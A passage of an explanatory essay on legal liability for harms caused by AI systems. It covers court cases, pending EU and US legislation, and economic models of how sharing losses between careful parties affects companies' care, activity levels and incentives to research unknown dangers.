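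The 33 per cent is Tesla's responsibility relative to McGee's, which is different from an injurer's share of 0.33 under a loss-sharing rule. If the jury had found no defect and adequate warnings, Tesla would have paid nothing, whereas under a loss-sharing rule with σ at 0.33, a blameless Tesla would still have owed a third of the loss. In principle, the victims bore none of the loss because they had done nothing wrong, while a loss-sharing rule deliberately leaves part of it with a blameless victim. Punitive damages, which made up most of the award, would not apply in a case where everyone took due care.

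Neither the Florida jury nor the Hangzhou court split an AI loss between parties who were not at fault, and the Chinese commentaries on the 2026 opinions mention no judgment that did. One may exist, since many decisions go unpublished and most disputes settle. But companies have no known example they could use to estimate their share of such a loss.

### Do judges treat self-driving cars fairly?

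Dividing a loss by fault works only if judges can recognise a careful defendant. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested this in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) by giving 933 American trial judges hypothetical accidents. Some judges read about a human-driven vehicle and others about a self-driving one. The judges assigned more liability to the self-driving vehicle and treated an injury it caused as more serious. The researchers link this to a general tendency to dislike harm from artificial sources more than harm from natural ones.

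Judges who answer a short questionnaire hear no witnesses or lawyers, and in 2022 few had probably ridden in a driverless taxi. Familiarity may since have reduced the effect. If it persists, a negligence rule protects AI companies less than it appears to. A company that met every standard might still lose because the judge is uneasy about the machine, much as Chinese courts found negligence in drowning cases after the legislature had restricted open loss sharing. The second result is also a problem for strict liability, because a bias in valuing injuries increases damages under any rule.

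### Bills to add liability and bills to remove it

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for a regulation imposing strict liability on operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators would have paid for harm regardless of how careful they had been, up to €2 million for death or injury, except in cases of force majeure. The European Commission's milder draft AI Liability Directive of September 2022 still required fault but would have helped claimants prove their cases. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach had caused the system's harmful output.

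The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. The new product liability directive covers some of the same claims, but claims for purely financial losses still depend on contracts or on national law, which usually requires fault. The draft would not have helped the woman in the robot case anyway, because the company had broken no duty.

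One bill in the United States Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous product. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems for clients, provided the developers publish information about how the systems work and where they fail. Under that bill, if a careful doctor relied on a well-documented system and it made an error nobody could have anticipated, the patient would bear the whole loss. Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they pass first.

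A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed making developers of advanced AI models liable to people who were not using the model if the system did something that would be a tort had a human done it. A court would examine the system's conduct and ignore how carefully the company built it. A human courier who steered into a woman on a clear pavement would almost certainly be negligent, so a company covered by such a rule would have to pay for the same swerve by its machine, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

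California enacted a narrower law, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault. The robot company would hardly need the autonomy argument, because its most important defense is that the harm was unforeseeable.

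### Is fault the right default?

Xiao Wan, the head of the Hangzhou court's division for cross-border trade, defends fault liability in the Zhejiang newspaper. She says a conventional product has a known shape, function and range of risks, but a chatbot produces a new answer to each open-ended request, so a court has no fixed product to inspect. She argues that strict liability at this stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation, while a fault rule lets courts adjust the duty of care case by case as the technology changes, and companies learn from each judgment what the law requires. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University similarly says in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a state television interview, that if developers are liable only when at fault, fear of constant lawsuits will not discourage them.

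Xiao's argument about learning is good for known failures. Every chatbot provider can learn from the Hangzhou judgment that it should display warnings and use the accuracy measures its competitors use. But the judgment may also encourage providers to do no more than that. A company that meets the industry's normal standard is safe from liability, so research that would reveal a danger its competitors have missed gains it nothing in court, and might even create a duty to deal with that danger.

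The court's third reason was that providers cannot foresee or control what their models generate. That explains why a provider is not to blame, but users can foresee and control even less, so it does not justify leaving the loss with them. Holmes would still leave it with them, but the provider collects fees and can spread losses, which are reasons to shift the loss to the provider. Those reasons are stronger when the victim never chose to use the system.

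Fault is also hard for victims to prove, because the company holds the logs and the test results. The 2026 opinions reduce this disadvantage. Sun explains that if a company refuses without good reason to hand over electronic data, a court may accept the other side's claim about what the data would show. Ji Xuehong, who studies the car industry at North China University of Technology, told National Business Daily that the better-informed party should carry more of the burden of proof. That would help people whose loss resulted from hidden carelessness, but not people whose loss was nobody's fault, because even complete evidence would only show that they have no claim.

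Neither the Hangzhou judgment nor the accounts of the 2026 opinions measure the chilling effect. China's own car market offers a rough comparison, since manufacturers there have been liable for defects without fault throughout the spread of driver assistance. According to official figures for 2026 in Legal Daily, 70.5 per cent of new cars can steer and control their speed together under a driver's supervision, and 34.2 per cent offer assisted navigation on city streets. Liability without fault evidently did not stop manufacturers from selling these systems. But the driver remains responsible for supervising them and bears much of the legal risk, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems that work alone. The two models that China approved in December 2025 for trials in parts of Beijing and Chongqing will be a better test, because under set conditions they drive themselves and the person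 behind the wheel takes over only when prompted.

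## Does splitting the loss make careful parties less careful?

Whether splitting a loss makes a company less careful depends on what the company would have to pay if it were careless. Early economic writers on liability, such as John Prather Brown in 1973, distrusted loss sharing because a company that expects to bear only half of a loss seems to have only half as much reason to prevent it.

Suppose due care costs the robot company $1 per trip and cuts the expected accident loss from $8 to $4. (Real figures would be far smaller.) Suppose also that a court makes the company pay a share σ of every loss, however careful it was. A careful trip then costs the company 1 + 4σ dollars in care and expected payments, and a careless trip costs 8σ dollars. If σ is 0.2, the company pays $1.80 for a careful trip and $1.60 for a careless one, so it drops the precautions. Taking care saves the company money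 only if σ is above 0.25.

A rule that shares only the residual loss avoids this problem. The company pays the share σ if it took due care, but the whole loss if it was careless and the pedestrian was not. A careless trip therefore costs the company $8 whatever σ is, while a careful one costs between $1 and $5. Being careful always saves the company money, though the saving shrinks as its share grows, from $7 per trip under negligence to $3 under strict liability.

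### Four combinations of care

Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi (2014), in *Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties*, prove a general version of this result. In their model an injurer and a victim are strangers who care only about their average gains and losses. Each chooses a care level and an activity level. For the robot company and a pedestrian, there are four possibilities:

| | Pedestrian took due care | Pedestrian was careless |
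|---|---|---|
| **Company took due care** | Company pays σ, pedestrian bears 1 − σ | Pedestrian bears everything |
| **Company was careless** | Company pays everything | Company pays θ, pedestrian bears 1 − θ |

Let U be what the company gains from its trips after paying for care, and let L be the expected accident loss. If the pedestrian is careful, the company ends up with U − σL when it takes due care and U − L when it does not.

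The proof first shows that a company would not take less than due care. A careless company bears the whole loss, so it would want to make U − L as large as possible. If the court has set the standard sensibly, U − L is larger at due care than at any lower level. A company would therefore prefer due care even if it still had to pay for the whole loss, and with due care it pays only σL. It has no reason to exceed the standard either, because extra care would not be worth its cost even to a company that bore the whole loss, and this company bears only part of it.

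Both sides might still be careless at once, each counting on the other's carelessness. This would last only if each preferred being careless and bearing part of the loss to taking due care and bearing none. Together, they would then have to be better off being careless and paying for all the accidents than taking due care and paying for none. That is impossible if due care is worth taking, so at least one of them will switch to due care.

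The proof needs four assumptions:

- An extra robot trip is at least as dangerous when more people are walking, and an extra walk when more robots are running.
- Raising a low standard of care encourages an activity by making it safer, while raising a high standard discourages it by making it expensive.
- A party that bore the whole loss would gain from taking more care whenever its care was low.
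- Each side's standard is the best one for society, taking the other side's care and activity as given.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because it largely rules out people changing how much of an activity they do in response to the other side's care. If robots slowed down in crowds, more people might walk among them. The standards must also be low enough that a party bearing the whole loss would meet them willingly. Where these conditions fail, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues propose lowering the standard to the level such a party would choose, which guarantees compliance at any σ but may require less care than is ideal.

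The crucial cells in the table are the two in which only one party was careless. Satish Jain and Ram Singh proved in *Efficient Liability Rules* (2002) that, if activity levels are fixed, a liability rule produces efficient care if and only if a lone careless party bears the entire loss. Lawmakers can then divide the loss between two careful parties however they like. This result assumes that courts compare each party's care with a fixed standard. If courts instead ask whether a party left out some precaution that was worth its cost, as Hand did with the barge's missing attendant, no liability rule is efficient in general. Chinese courts often broke Jain and Singh's condition by also using equitable liability to split losses with careless defendants.

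### How many trips?

If σ makes no difference to due care, the reason to choose one value over another must be its effect on something else. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, points to the activity level, or how often people do the risky activity. Under negligence a careful driver may take the car out "on a mere whim", while under strict liability he goes only if the drive is worth more to him than the damages he expects to pay. Businesses that have to pay for accidents, such as taxi firms, raise their prices, so people take fewer taxis.

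Suppose the robot company's nth trip of the day is worth 10.5 − n dollars after the cost of care, so the first is worth $9.50 and the tenth 50 cents. Each careful trip still causes an expected loss of $4. The company keeps adding trips until the next one is worth less than the company's share of that loss.

| Company's share σ | Trips per day | Value of the trips | Expected accident loss | Social surplus |
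|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (negligence) | 10 | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | $48 | $32 | $16 |
| 1 (strict liability) | 6 | $42 | $24 | $18 |

Six trips are best, because the seventh is worth $3.50 and causes $4 of harm. An equal split still achieves most of the possible improvement over negligence, because the two trips it eliminates are the most wasteful. In every row, a company would earn less by being careless. It would face $8 of liability per trip, make only three trips and earn $4.50 a day, while a careful company earns at least $18.

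Shavell points out that the activity level need not be a number of trips. It matters because courts leave it out of the standard of care, so the same reasoning applies to any precaution they leave out, including safety research. Singh (2006), in *On the Existence and Efficiency of Equilibria Under Liability Rules*, gives the example of a court that can establish how fast a driver was going but not whether the driver kept up the brake fluid.

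Suppose that cleaning the robots' sensors more often costs 60 cents per trip and prevents $1 of expected loss, and that no court could find out afterwards whether the company did it. The company will do the extra cleaning only if its share of the loss, σ, is above 0.6. For hidden precautions like this, an equal split makes a careful company less careful than strict liability would, but no less careful than negligence would, because the company wouldn't do the extra cleaning under negligence either.

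### What if pedestrians can change their behaviour too?

Strict liability would be best, and sharing a compromise, if only the company's choices mattered, but pedestrians also decide how much to walk where robots run. Shavell considered strict liability with the usual exception that careless victims cannot recover damages. Careful pedestrians are then fully compensated, so they have no reason to consider the risk of accidents when deciding how far to walk. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so it has no reason to consider that risk when deciding how much to run its robots. Shavell described choosing between the two rules as choosing "the lesser of two evils".

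He also proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can get both activity levels right. The company must bear the whole expected loss to choose the right number of trips, and so must the pedestrian to choose the right number of walks, but they can't both bear all of it because their shares add up to one. A tax on robot trips combined with a negligence rule would solve the problem. So would making the company pay the full loss to somebody other than the victim, which economists call decoupling. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, think decoupling is politically hopeless, and add that a victim who collected nothing would have no reason to sue.

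Suppose the pedestrian's walks have the same values as the robot trips, and each walk adds $4 to the expected loss on top of what the robots add.

| Company's share σ | Robot trips | Walks | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | $28 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | $32 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | $28 |

Six trips and six walks would yield $36, but no value of σ leads to that result. An equal split still does better than either extreme, because it cuts the least valuable trips and the least valuable walks.

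Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues derive a formula for cases like this, in which each activity adds separately to the loss and the value of an extra trip falls as fast as that of an extra walk:

σ* = l_I² / (l_I² + l_V²)

Here l_I is the expected loss that one more unit of the injurer's activity adds when everyone takes due care, and l_V is the same for the victim's activity. If each adds $4, the best share is 0.5. If a robot trip adds $4 and a walk adds $1, the best share is 16/17, or about 0.94. The losses are squared because the volume of the riskier activity responds more to a change in σ, and each unit by which that activity falls prevents more harm.

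For delivery robots, the best share is probably close to 1. People need to walk, and few would walk more because a company would pay for their injuries. Shavell used a similar argument to explain why the law imposes strict liability on unusually dangerous activities such as keeping wild animals, where the victims are mostly people going about their normal lives. American courts generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell (2019) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that they should drop this requirement, which could otherwise protect robot companies from strict liability once robots are common.

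The formula also fits collisions poorly, because it treats the robots' contribution to the loss as independent of how many people are walking, yet a robot on an empty pavement cannot hit anyone. In Shavell's model, the expected loss is proportional to trips multiplied by walks. Singh proves that some sharing is still better than none in such a model. Under negligence, the company's last trips are worth almost nothing to it, so a tiny share of liability stops them with little loss of benefit and prevents accidents. The pedestrian, who bears the whole loss, has already balanced the value of walking against its danger, so a slight increase in walking does hardly any harm. The same reasoning works in reverse if we start from strict liability.

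Carbonara and colleagues conclude, however, that when activities are much more dangerous together than apart, putting the whole loss on one side may be best because it drives that side away. On a trail, for example, separating pedestrians and cyclists may be safer than having a moderate number of each.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the only danger is that robots and pedestrians meet, and each combination of one trip and one walk adds 90 cents to the expected loss. Under negligence the company makes ten trips, the pedestrian takes one walk, and the surplus is $50.50. With an equal split there are seven of each, and the surplus falls to $46.90. If the parties could adjust their activity in very small steps, Singh's argument would favour giving the company a share slightly above zero, but the gain would be tiny, and a court that went straight to half would reduce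 the surplus. Few cities would want to keep people from walking to make room for deliveries, however large the surplus.

Singh also warns that sharing can create more than one stable combination of activity levels, so a lawmaker might choose a sensible σ and still not know which combination would result.

### Dividing losses between activities

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, proposed sharing faultless losses long before anyone had modeled the idea formally. In 1965 he argued that a system based on fault discourages only accidents caused by carelessness, although preventing other accidents is valuable too. If a walker, a cyclist and a driver had an accident and none was at fault, he would have divided the cost among walking, cycling and driving. Activities that led to more frequent and more serious accidents would be charged more.

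This proposal partly solves the problem of measuring each side's contribution to one collision, because the shares depend on each activity's record over many accidents. A record of collisions between robots and pedestrians would not be enough, because each involves both. But robots also hit bicycles and bus shelters, and pedestrians also walk into lamp posts, so insurers could compare the overall records. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues regard their formula as consistent with Calabresi's idea, though it favours the safer activity more strongly. If a robot trip adds $4 to the expected loss and a walk adds $2, the company pays two thirds of the loss under a simple proportional split and 80 per cent under the formula.

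Comparative causation divides a loss according to how much each party contributed to causing it. The rule applies when both parties were careful or both were careless. If only one was careless, that party bears the whole loss. In *The Efficiency of Comparative Causation*, Parisi and Singh (2010) show that the rule preserves the incentive to take due care and gives both parties some reason to moderate their activity. A year earlier, in *Efficiency of Equilibria Under Comparative Causation*, Parisi and Singh (2009) had concluded that the rule achieves fairness at the expense of efficiency. Both conclusions can be true, because a rule can lead to the right level of care but the wrong level of activity. A party's causal contribution to an accident may not equal the share of the loss that would produce the best level of activity.

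Calabresi later argued that a loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have reduced the costs of accidents at the lowest expense. That sounds like an all-or-nothing test, but Carbonara and colleagues break it down into six considerations and find that each can favour sharing:

| Consideration | Sharing is better if | One party should bear the loss if |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The activities are about equally risky | One is much riskier (that party pays) |
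| Value | The activities are about equally valuable | One is much less valuable (that party pays) |
| Risk and value together | The more valuable activity is also the riskier | One is both riskier and less valuable (that party pays) |
| Interaction | A mixture is safer than a lot of one activity | Mixing them multiplies the danger |
| Scale | Each extra unit of either activity is worth less than the last | Extra units of one activity are worth more and more (the other party pays) |
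| Attitude to risk | Both parties dislike risk | Only one does (the other party pays) |

They illustrate the third row with a truck and a car that collide in bad weather. If the truck's journey is more valuable but also more dangerous, a negligence rule would lead to too much trucking and strict liability would lead to too much car travel, so splitting the loss may be better than either.

In the robot case, risk and attitude to risk both favour placing more of the loss on the company, because its robots are more dangerous than someone on foot and it can absorb the loss more easily. The relative value of the two activities is debatable. The company's best argument is probably scale, because each trip produces data that may make later trips cheaper and safer, though that benefit presumably levels off as the fleet grows.

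The proofs behind the first two rows vary one consideration at a time and assume that the parties are otherwise alike, so a court cannot use them to weigh risk against attitude to risk when the two conflict. Carbonara and colleagues admit that judges will struggle to measure some of these factors, and argue that sharing the loss is sensible when a court doesn't know them. The trip example supports their argument. Suppose a court knows that only one side's activity is dangerous, but has no idea which. If it puts the whole loss on one side, the surplus from the dangerous activity is $18 if it guesses right and $10 if it guesses wrong, or $14 on average. If it splits the loss equally, the surplus is $16 either way. In a case involving a robot and a pedestrian, however, a court will usually have some idea which side's activity creates the danger.

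### What if the court gets it wrong?

The proof that sharing losses does not reduce care assumes that courts know the right standard and can tell who met it. Real courts make mistakes in both directions, and the two kinds affect the company differently.

Suppose a company's shortcuts are so well hidden in its software that courts overlook them nine times out of ten. Under negligence, a careless trip then costs 80 cents in expected liability, less than the $1 that care costs, so the company is careless. With an equal split, a careful trip costs the company $3 and a careless one costs $4.40, because it pays the whole loss when a court catches the shortcut and half when it does not. Sharing therefore makes the company more careful than negligence would. Strict liability would have the same effect without requiring the court to detect the shortcuts.

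When standards are vague, a court may instead find a careful company negligent. Suppose this happens half the time, and the company can prevent it by spending $1.50 per trip on paperwork that makes nobody safer. Under negligence, the paperwork saves $2 of expected liability, so the company pays for it. With an equal split, the paperwork saves only $1, because even a company the court clears must pay half the loss. The company therefore skips it. Sharing reduces wasteful defensive spending, but it creates a new uncertainty for a company that cannot predict σ.

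Sharing can also weaken care if a court cannot tell which side could have prevented the accident. *The Filtering Effect of Sharing Rules* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) gives an example of a $100 loss that only one party could have avoided. That party is the injurer in 60 per cent of cases and the victim in 40 per cent, and the precaution is equally likely to cost $30 or $70. If the injurer always pays, it takes the precaution whenever it can, and only the 40 per cent of accidents that the victim could have prevented still happen. If the court makes the injurer bear $60 and the victim $40, whoever could prevent the accident does so when the precaution costs $30 but not when it costs $70, so half of the accidents happen.

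More accidents happen under sharing, but they are ones that would have been expensive to prevent. An accident that would have cost $70 to avoid wastes only $30, while one that would have cost $30 wastes $70. The expected waste is $15 with sharing and $20 if the injurer always pays. The paper gives the second figure as $30, apparently because it multiplies by the percentage of accidents prevented. Someone who cares more about the number of injuries than about total cost would still prefer the injurer to pay.

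Sharing may not generally make court errors less harmful. Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar showed that distorting two parties' care slightly is not always better than distorting one party's care a lot, an objection that Dari Mattiacci and de Geest discuss.

### What if either side could be the victim?

The choice of σ matters less when people do not know in advance whether they will cause an accident or suffer one. If π is the probability that a party turns out to be the injurer, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues calculate its expected share of the loss as

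πσ + (1 − π)(1 − σ).

Suppose two companies' robots sometimes collide, and each is equally likely to damage the other. Then π is one half, and each company's expected share is also one half, whatever σ is. Each company therefore has the same reason to limit its trips under negligence as under strict liability. Splitting each loss would only make the companies' losses less variable. But a pedestrian almost never injures a robot, so in those accidents π is close to 1 for the company and its expected share is nearly σ.

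They suggest that this may explain why loss sharing is so rare. They believed that legal systems had not yet developed any way to divide losses between careful parties, and that traffic accidents, for instance, might not need one because drivers are uncertain about their roles. But China had had such a rule since 1986, and India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 gave people hurt in road accidents partial compensation even if neither side had been negligent. Germany divides blameless losses between the keepers of colliding vehicles, where sharing should affect incentives least because roles are uncertain. They acknowledge that the explanation does not work when the parties are in very different positions, such as a polluting factory and its neighbors. A robot company and a pedestrian are also in very different positions. China's rule covered such pairs, but its courts did not set the shares by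 the riskiness of each activity, so we cannot learn from their decisions how well the model's σ would work.

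## Does it pay to look for unknown dangers when their cost is shared?

Sharing a loss that was nobody's fault doesn't stop a company from taking precautions that a court can check. Looking for new dangers is different, because anything the company finds changes what a court will expect of it. Once the robot company's engineers know what can make a robot swerve, the company has to fix the problem or pay in full for the accidents that follow.

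Economists disagree about whether making a company pay for unknown dangers changes what it does. Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, who wrote a German textbook on the economics of private law, argue that it cannot affect care, because nobody can base a precaution on a danger they don't know about. As Faure and colleagues summarise the argument, a company that took more care still wouldn't know about the danger. It couldn't choose a better activity level either, because it doesn't know how much the danger adds to expected losses. It might stop the activity out of fear, which would be a waste if the activity was worth having.

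This argument is convincing for precautions against one particular danger, but it treats the company's ignorance as fixed. Schäfer and Ott concede that society needs an incentive to investigate activities that seem harmless, and that liability can provide one. *Or Should Have Known*, an essay on foreseeability in law and economics, explains that people cannot take care unless they know which actions are likely to cause harm, so a duty to take care creates a demand for that knowledge.

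### When does liability pay for research?

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that whether it pays to look for unknown dangers depends on the liability rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot company can spend $0.3 million simulating its robots at night. There is a 10 per cent chance that the software contains a serious flaw, which the simulations would certainly reveal. If nobody finds the flaw, it will cause $10 million of injuries. Fixing it costs $4 million, which is too much to spend when there is only a 10 per cent chance that the flaw exists.

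Without the simulations, the expected accident loss is $1 million. With them, the company spends $0.3 million and has a 10 per cent chance of needing to spend another $4 million, so the expected total is $0.7 million. The research is therefore worth $0.3 million to society.

Under strict liability the company pays all these costs itself, so it runs the simulations. Faure and colleagues explain that any company under strict liability does research exactly when the research is worth its cost, because the company also keeps the savings if it learns that the activity is safer than it thought and some precautions are unnecessary.

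If courts instead judge negligence by what a company knew, an ignorant company owes nothing for the flaw, while one that runs the simulations expects to spend $0.7 million on research and repairs, so the company won't run them. It might still save money by finding out whether it could safely drop an expensive precaution, so this rule encourages companies to look for evidence that risks are lower than they thought.

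Courts can correct this by holding the company to what it should have known. The simulations cost $0.3 million and are expected to save $0.6 million, so a court would find a company that skips them careless and make it pay for the injuries. Skipping them then costs the company $1 million on average, so it is better off running them. If they cost $0.8 million instead, the court would not expect them and the company could rightly skip them. This rule leads to the right amount of research, but only if courts can work out what the research would have cost and how likely it was to find something.

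A negligence rule can also encourage too much research. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that a party gains more from information than society does if the information helps it meet the standard of care and so avoid all liability.

### What if the company bears only part of the loss?

The same example can illustrate loss sharing, although Shavell's results do not cover it. Let k be the cost of the research, q the chance that it finds a flaw, L the loss the flaw would cause and c the cost of fixing it. Society gains

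q(L − c) − k

from the research, while a company that bears a share σ of unforeseen losses gains

q(σL − c) − k.

| Company's share σ | Expected cost without research | Expected cost with research | Company's gain from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0.7 million | −$0.7 million |
| 0.2 | $0.2 million | $0.7 million | −$0.5 million |
| 0.5 | $0.5 million | $0.7 million | −$0.2 million |
| 0.7 | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $0 |
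| 1 | $1 million | $0.7 million | $0.3 million |

The company does the research only if σ is above 0.7. Sharing the loss reduces what the company pays for an accident it could not foresee, but not what it pays for the repair. Once the company knows about the flaw, it would be careless not to fix it, because a $4 million repair prevents a $10 million loss. So the company pays the full cost of a repair that mostly saves other people money.

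If σ is below 0.4, the company loses money by learning about a flaw, even if the information is free. At σ = 0.2, an unknown flaw costs the company $2 million and a known one costs it $4 million, so it would do better to decline a university laboratory's offer to test the software for free.

More generally, research pays for the company if

σ > c/L + k/(qL).

In the example, these two terms are 0.4 and 0.3. If a software patch could fix the flaw for $0.5 million, the first term would fall to 0.05 and the research would pay at any share above 0.35. A company that shares its losses therefore has more reason to look for problems that are cheap to fix than for those that would force it to retrain a whole system or withdraw a service, even when society would gain from knowing about the expensive ones.

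Raising σ from 0 to 0.5 would not change the company's decision here, but real companies have many possible research projects with different thresholds, and a larger share would make some of them worthwhile. Going from strict liability to an equal split would make some projects no longer worthwhile.

Even strict liability can be too weak to make companies look for unknown dangers if several of them could use the same finding. Suppose five companies run the same vision software, and each faces the $10 million loss and the $4 million repair. Simulations costing $2 million would save the five companies $3 million in total, but only $0.6 million each. None would pay for the work alone, whatever σ was. Faure and colleagues note that a regulator could do such research once and share the results, but they doubt that regulators would often discover entirely new risks, because companies are much closer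 to the technology.

Insurance can also make operators reluctant to learn about dangers. Suppose a small operator doesn't know whether its robots are dangerous and thinks both possibilities equally likely. Full insurance would cost $10,000 a year if insurers knew the robots were safe and $90,000 if they knew the robots were dangerous. While the danger is unknown, the operator can buy cover for $50,000. Finding out would help it choose better precautions, which might save $2,000 a year on average, but an owner who dislikes risk may prefer not to find out because of the equal chance of paying $10,000 or $90,000 for insurance.

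Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this can happen under both negligence and strict liability. In earlier work, they found that the problem disappears under one kind of negligence rule if insurers cannot tell whether a customer has investigated its own risk. A large AI company should be less affected because it can absorb such swings.

### Can courts make companies look?

If a court requires the research and can tell whether the company did it, σ no longer matters. A company that skipped the simulations is at fault, so it bears the whole $10 million loss if the flaw causes an accident. Skipping them therefore costs $1 million on average, compared with $0.7 million for running them.

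Courts will not notice every omission. If they notice with probability p, the company runs the simulations as long as

(1 − p)(1 − σ) < 0.3.

Suppose courts notice half the time when the company skips the research. Under negligence alone, the company would expect to pay only $0.5 million for skipping it, which is not enough to change its decision. An equal split alone would not be enough either. Combining the two rules raises the expected cost of skipping to $0.75 million, so the company does the research.

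American law already gives courts some ways to require companies to look for unknown dangers. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the rule that sellers are responsible for knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. It also compares the safety logs of AI systems to the radio receivers that courts once expected tugboats to carry for storm warnings, whether or not other tugs had them. On this view, a company that has such logs must act on them.

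A company that avoids confirming something it already suspects may be guilty of wilful blindness. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) suggests that, when a company uses AI to search its own records, a court might look for a cheap check that was almost certain to reveal the fact, and that the company chose not to run or set up its systems to avoid. A company that switched off an alarm would meet this test, but the robot company would not, because it has only a 10 per cent suspicion and would need to spend $0.3 million to investigate it.

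Lawmakers could instead charge a higher share to companies that did not test. Suppose σ is 0.8 for a company that skipped the simulations and 0.3 for one that ran them. Skipping them now costs the company $0.8 million on average, which is more than running them. If the share were 0.3 for everybody, skipping them would have been cheaper. The court only has to establish whether the company ran the simulations, not whether they were worth the cost.

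A company could exploit this rule by using a sham test to qualify for the lower share. If a $20,000 simulation that reveals nothing is enough, the company's expected cost is only $0.32 million, and it will choose that over real research. Somebody with technical knowledge has to define what counts as a test and keep the definition up to date.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes a similar choice for AI developers. A developer that kept its methods closed would be held responsible for every reported harm unless it could show that its model did not cause it. One that registered its training and operating practices with a public authority would be judged against a compliance standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, warns against giving certified companies blanket immunity. Keeping a certified company's share of losses above zero would avoid that, because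 the company would still pay something for dangers that the standard did not cover.

### Limiting damage without knowing the danger

Schäfer and Ott's argument is weakest for investment in control. A company cannot reduce the probability of a failure it has never imagined, but it may be able to reduce the harm. Suppose a lower top speed costs the robot company $0.2 million in lost business and halves the expected loss from unforeseen failures, from $1 million to $0.5 million. Society gains $0.3 million, the same as from the simulations, but the investment is worthwhile for the company even if it bears a much smaller share of the loss. The company saves 0.5σ million dollars, which is more than $0.2 million once σ exceeds 0.4.

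The threshold is lower because the company learns nothing from slowing the robot, so it takes on no duty to pay for a $4 million repair. In the example, the company's total expected cost is 0.2 + 0.5σ million dollars with the lower speed and $0.7 million with the simulations, so it prefers control to research whenever its share σ is below 1. Doing both would cost society $0.9 million, more than doing either alone, because the lower speed has already halved the loss by the time the simulations find the flaw.

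One control measure can also protect against many failures. If the software contained ten possible flaws like this one, the lower speed would save society $5 million a year for the same $0.2 million, and the company would adopt it at any share above 0.04. This comparison leaves out the benefit to other companies, which can use what the simulations reveal, whereas slowing a robot protects only the people near it.

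A court can check a robot's top speed, so due care would normally include a speed limit this cheap, and the company would have to adopt it even at σ = 0. The share matters more for controls that courts would struggle to judge, such as how much freedom a software agent has inside a company's network. A control may also fail together with the system it is meant to restrain. For example, a stop button that depends on the same faulty software would not halve the expected loss.

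### What if nobody can estimate the odds?

The calculations so far require a value for q, the chance that research will find something. *Or Should Have Known* objects to this treatment of ignorance. Economists usually assume that people have a complete list of possible events and are uncertain only about which will happen. The economist Israel Kirzner described a deeper condition, "sheer ignorance", in which people are unaware of some of what they do not know. A company in that condition cannot assign a probability to a swerve nobody has thought of.

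It may still be able to estimate how often testing finds serious flaws in general. If five of the last fifty rounds of simulation found one, 10 per cent is a reasonable guess for the next round. This answers part of the objection but does not help with dangers that no existing test would reveal. Control is the only safety investment in the example that could reduce those dangers.

Experts may know something about the odds of a harm but still disagree about them. One model of the vision software might predict a serious misreading every million trips, and an equally plausible model one every ten thousand. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, calls this ambiguity and assumes that people dislike it as well as ordinary risk. In his model, the cost of uncertainty to each side rises with the square of the loss it bears. If two people who are equally averse to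 uncertainty split a loss evenly, their combined cost of uncertainty is therefore half what it would be if one of them bore the whole loss.

If we hold the company's care fixed, the share that minimises this cost is

σ = Ψ_V / (Ψ_I + Ψ_V),

where Ψ_I and Ψ_V measure how costly uncertainty is for the injurer and the victim. If the same uncertain loss is nine times as costly for the pedestrian as for the company, the company should bear 90 per cent. Changes in care complicate the calculation, but Franzoni still finds that the best damages under strict liability are somewhat less than the full loss.

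He prefers strict liability to negligence when the injurer minds uncertainty less than the victim, or can estimate the danger more precisely. Both are probably true of a robot company compared with a pedestrian. Negligence is better when the harm is spread over so many people that each loses very little, as when a chatbot's mistake costs a million users a dollar each.

Franzoni also finds that ambiguity can count against a precaution. If a new sensor reduces accidents on average but makes their number harder to predict, courts should be slower to require it, because predictability has value in itself in his model. Franzoni assumes nobody can resolve the uncertainty, but his formula suggests what narrowing it would be worth. Because the cost of ambiguity depends on the square of the loss, a company that bears half the loss would gain only a quarter as much from reducing its own ambiguity as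 one that bears all of it. He excludes scientifically unknowable dangers, so his results apply to cases where the odds are disputed, not to a swerve that nobody had imagined.

### Courts that judge with hindsight

A company deciding how much research to do also has to guess what a court will know by the time of trial. In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, Ben-Shahar examines courts that judge a design by what years of use have revealed, as in the asbestos litigation. Even judges who reject hindsight in principle may find it hard to ignore what they learned during the trial.

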